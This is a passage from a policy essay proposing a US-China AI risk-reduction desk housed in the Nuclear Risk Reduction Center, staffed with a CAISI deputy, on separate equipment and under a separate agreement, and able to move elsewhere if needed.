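Most of these problems concern the link and its name, and sharing a night shift would not make them worse. The United States could put an AI desk in the NRRC, give it a deputy from CAISI, and connect it to Beijing on separate equipment under a separate agreement. China would then deal with an AI risk reduction center, as Karson and Koh propose, and would not have to join a nuclear arrangement. If AI warnings became so frequent that they distracted the watch officers from missile notices, or if Beijing refused to deal with an office inside the NRRC, the desk could move elsewhere and keep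 its procedures.
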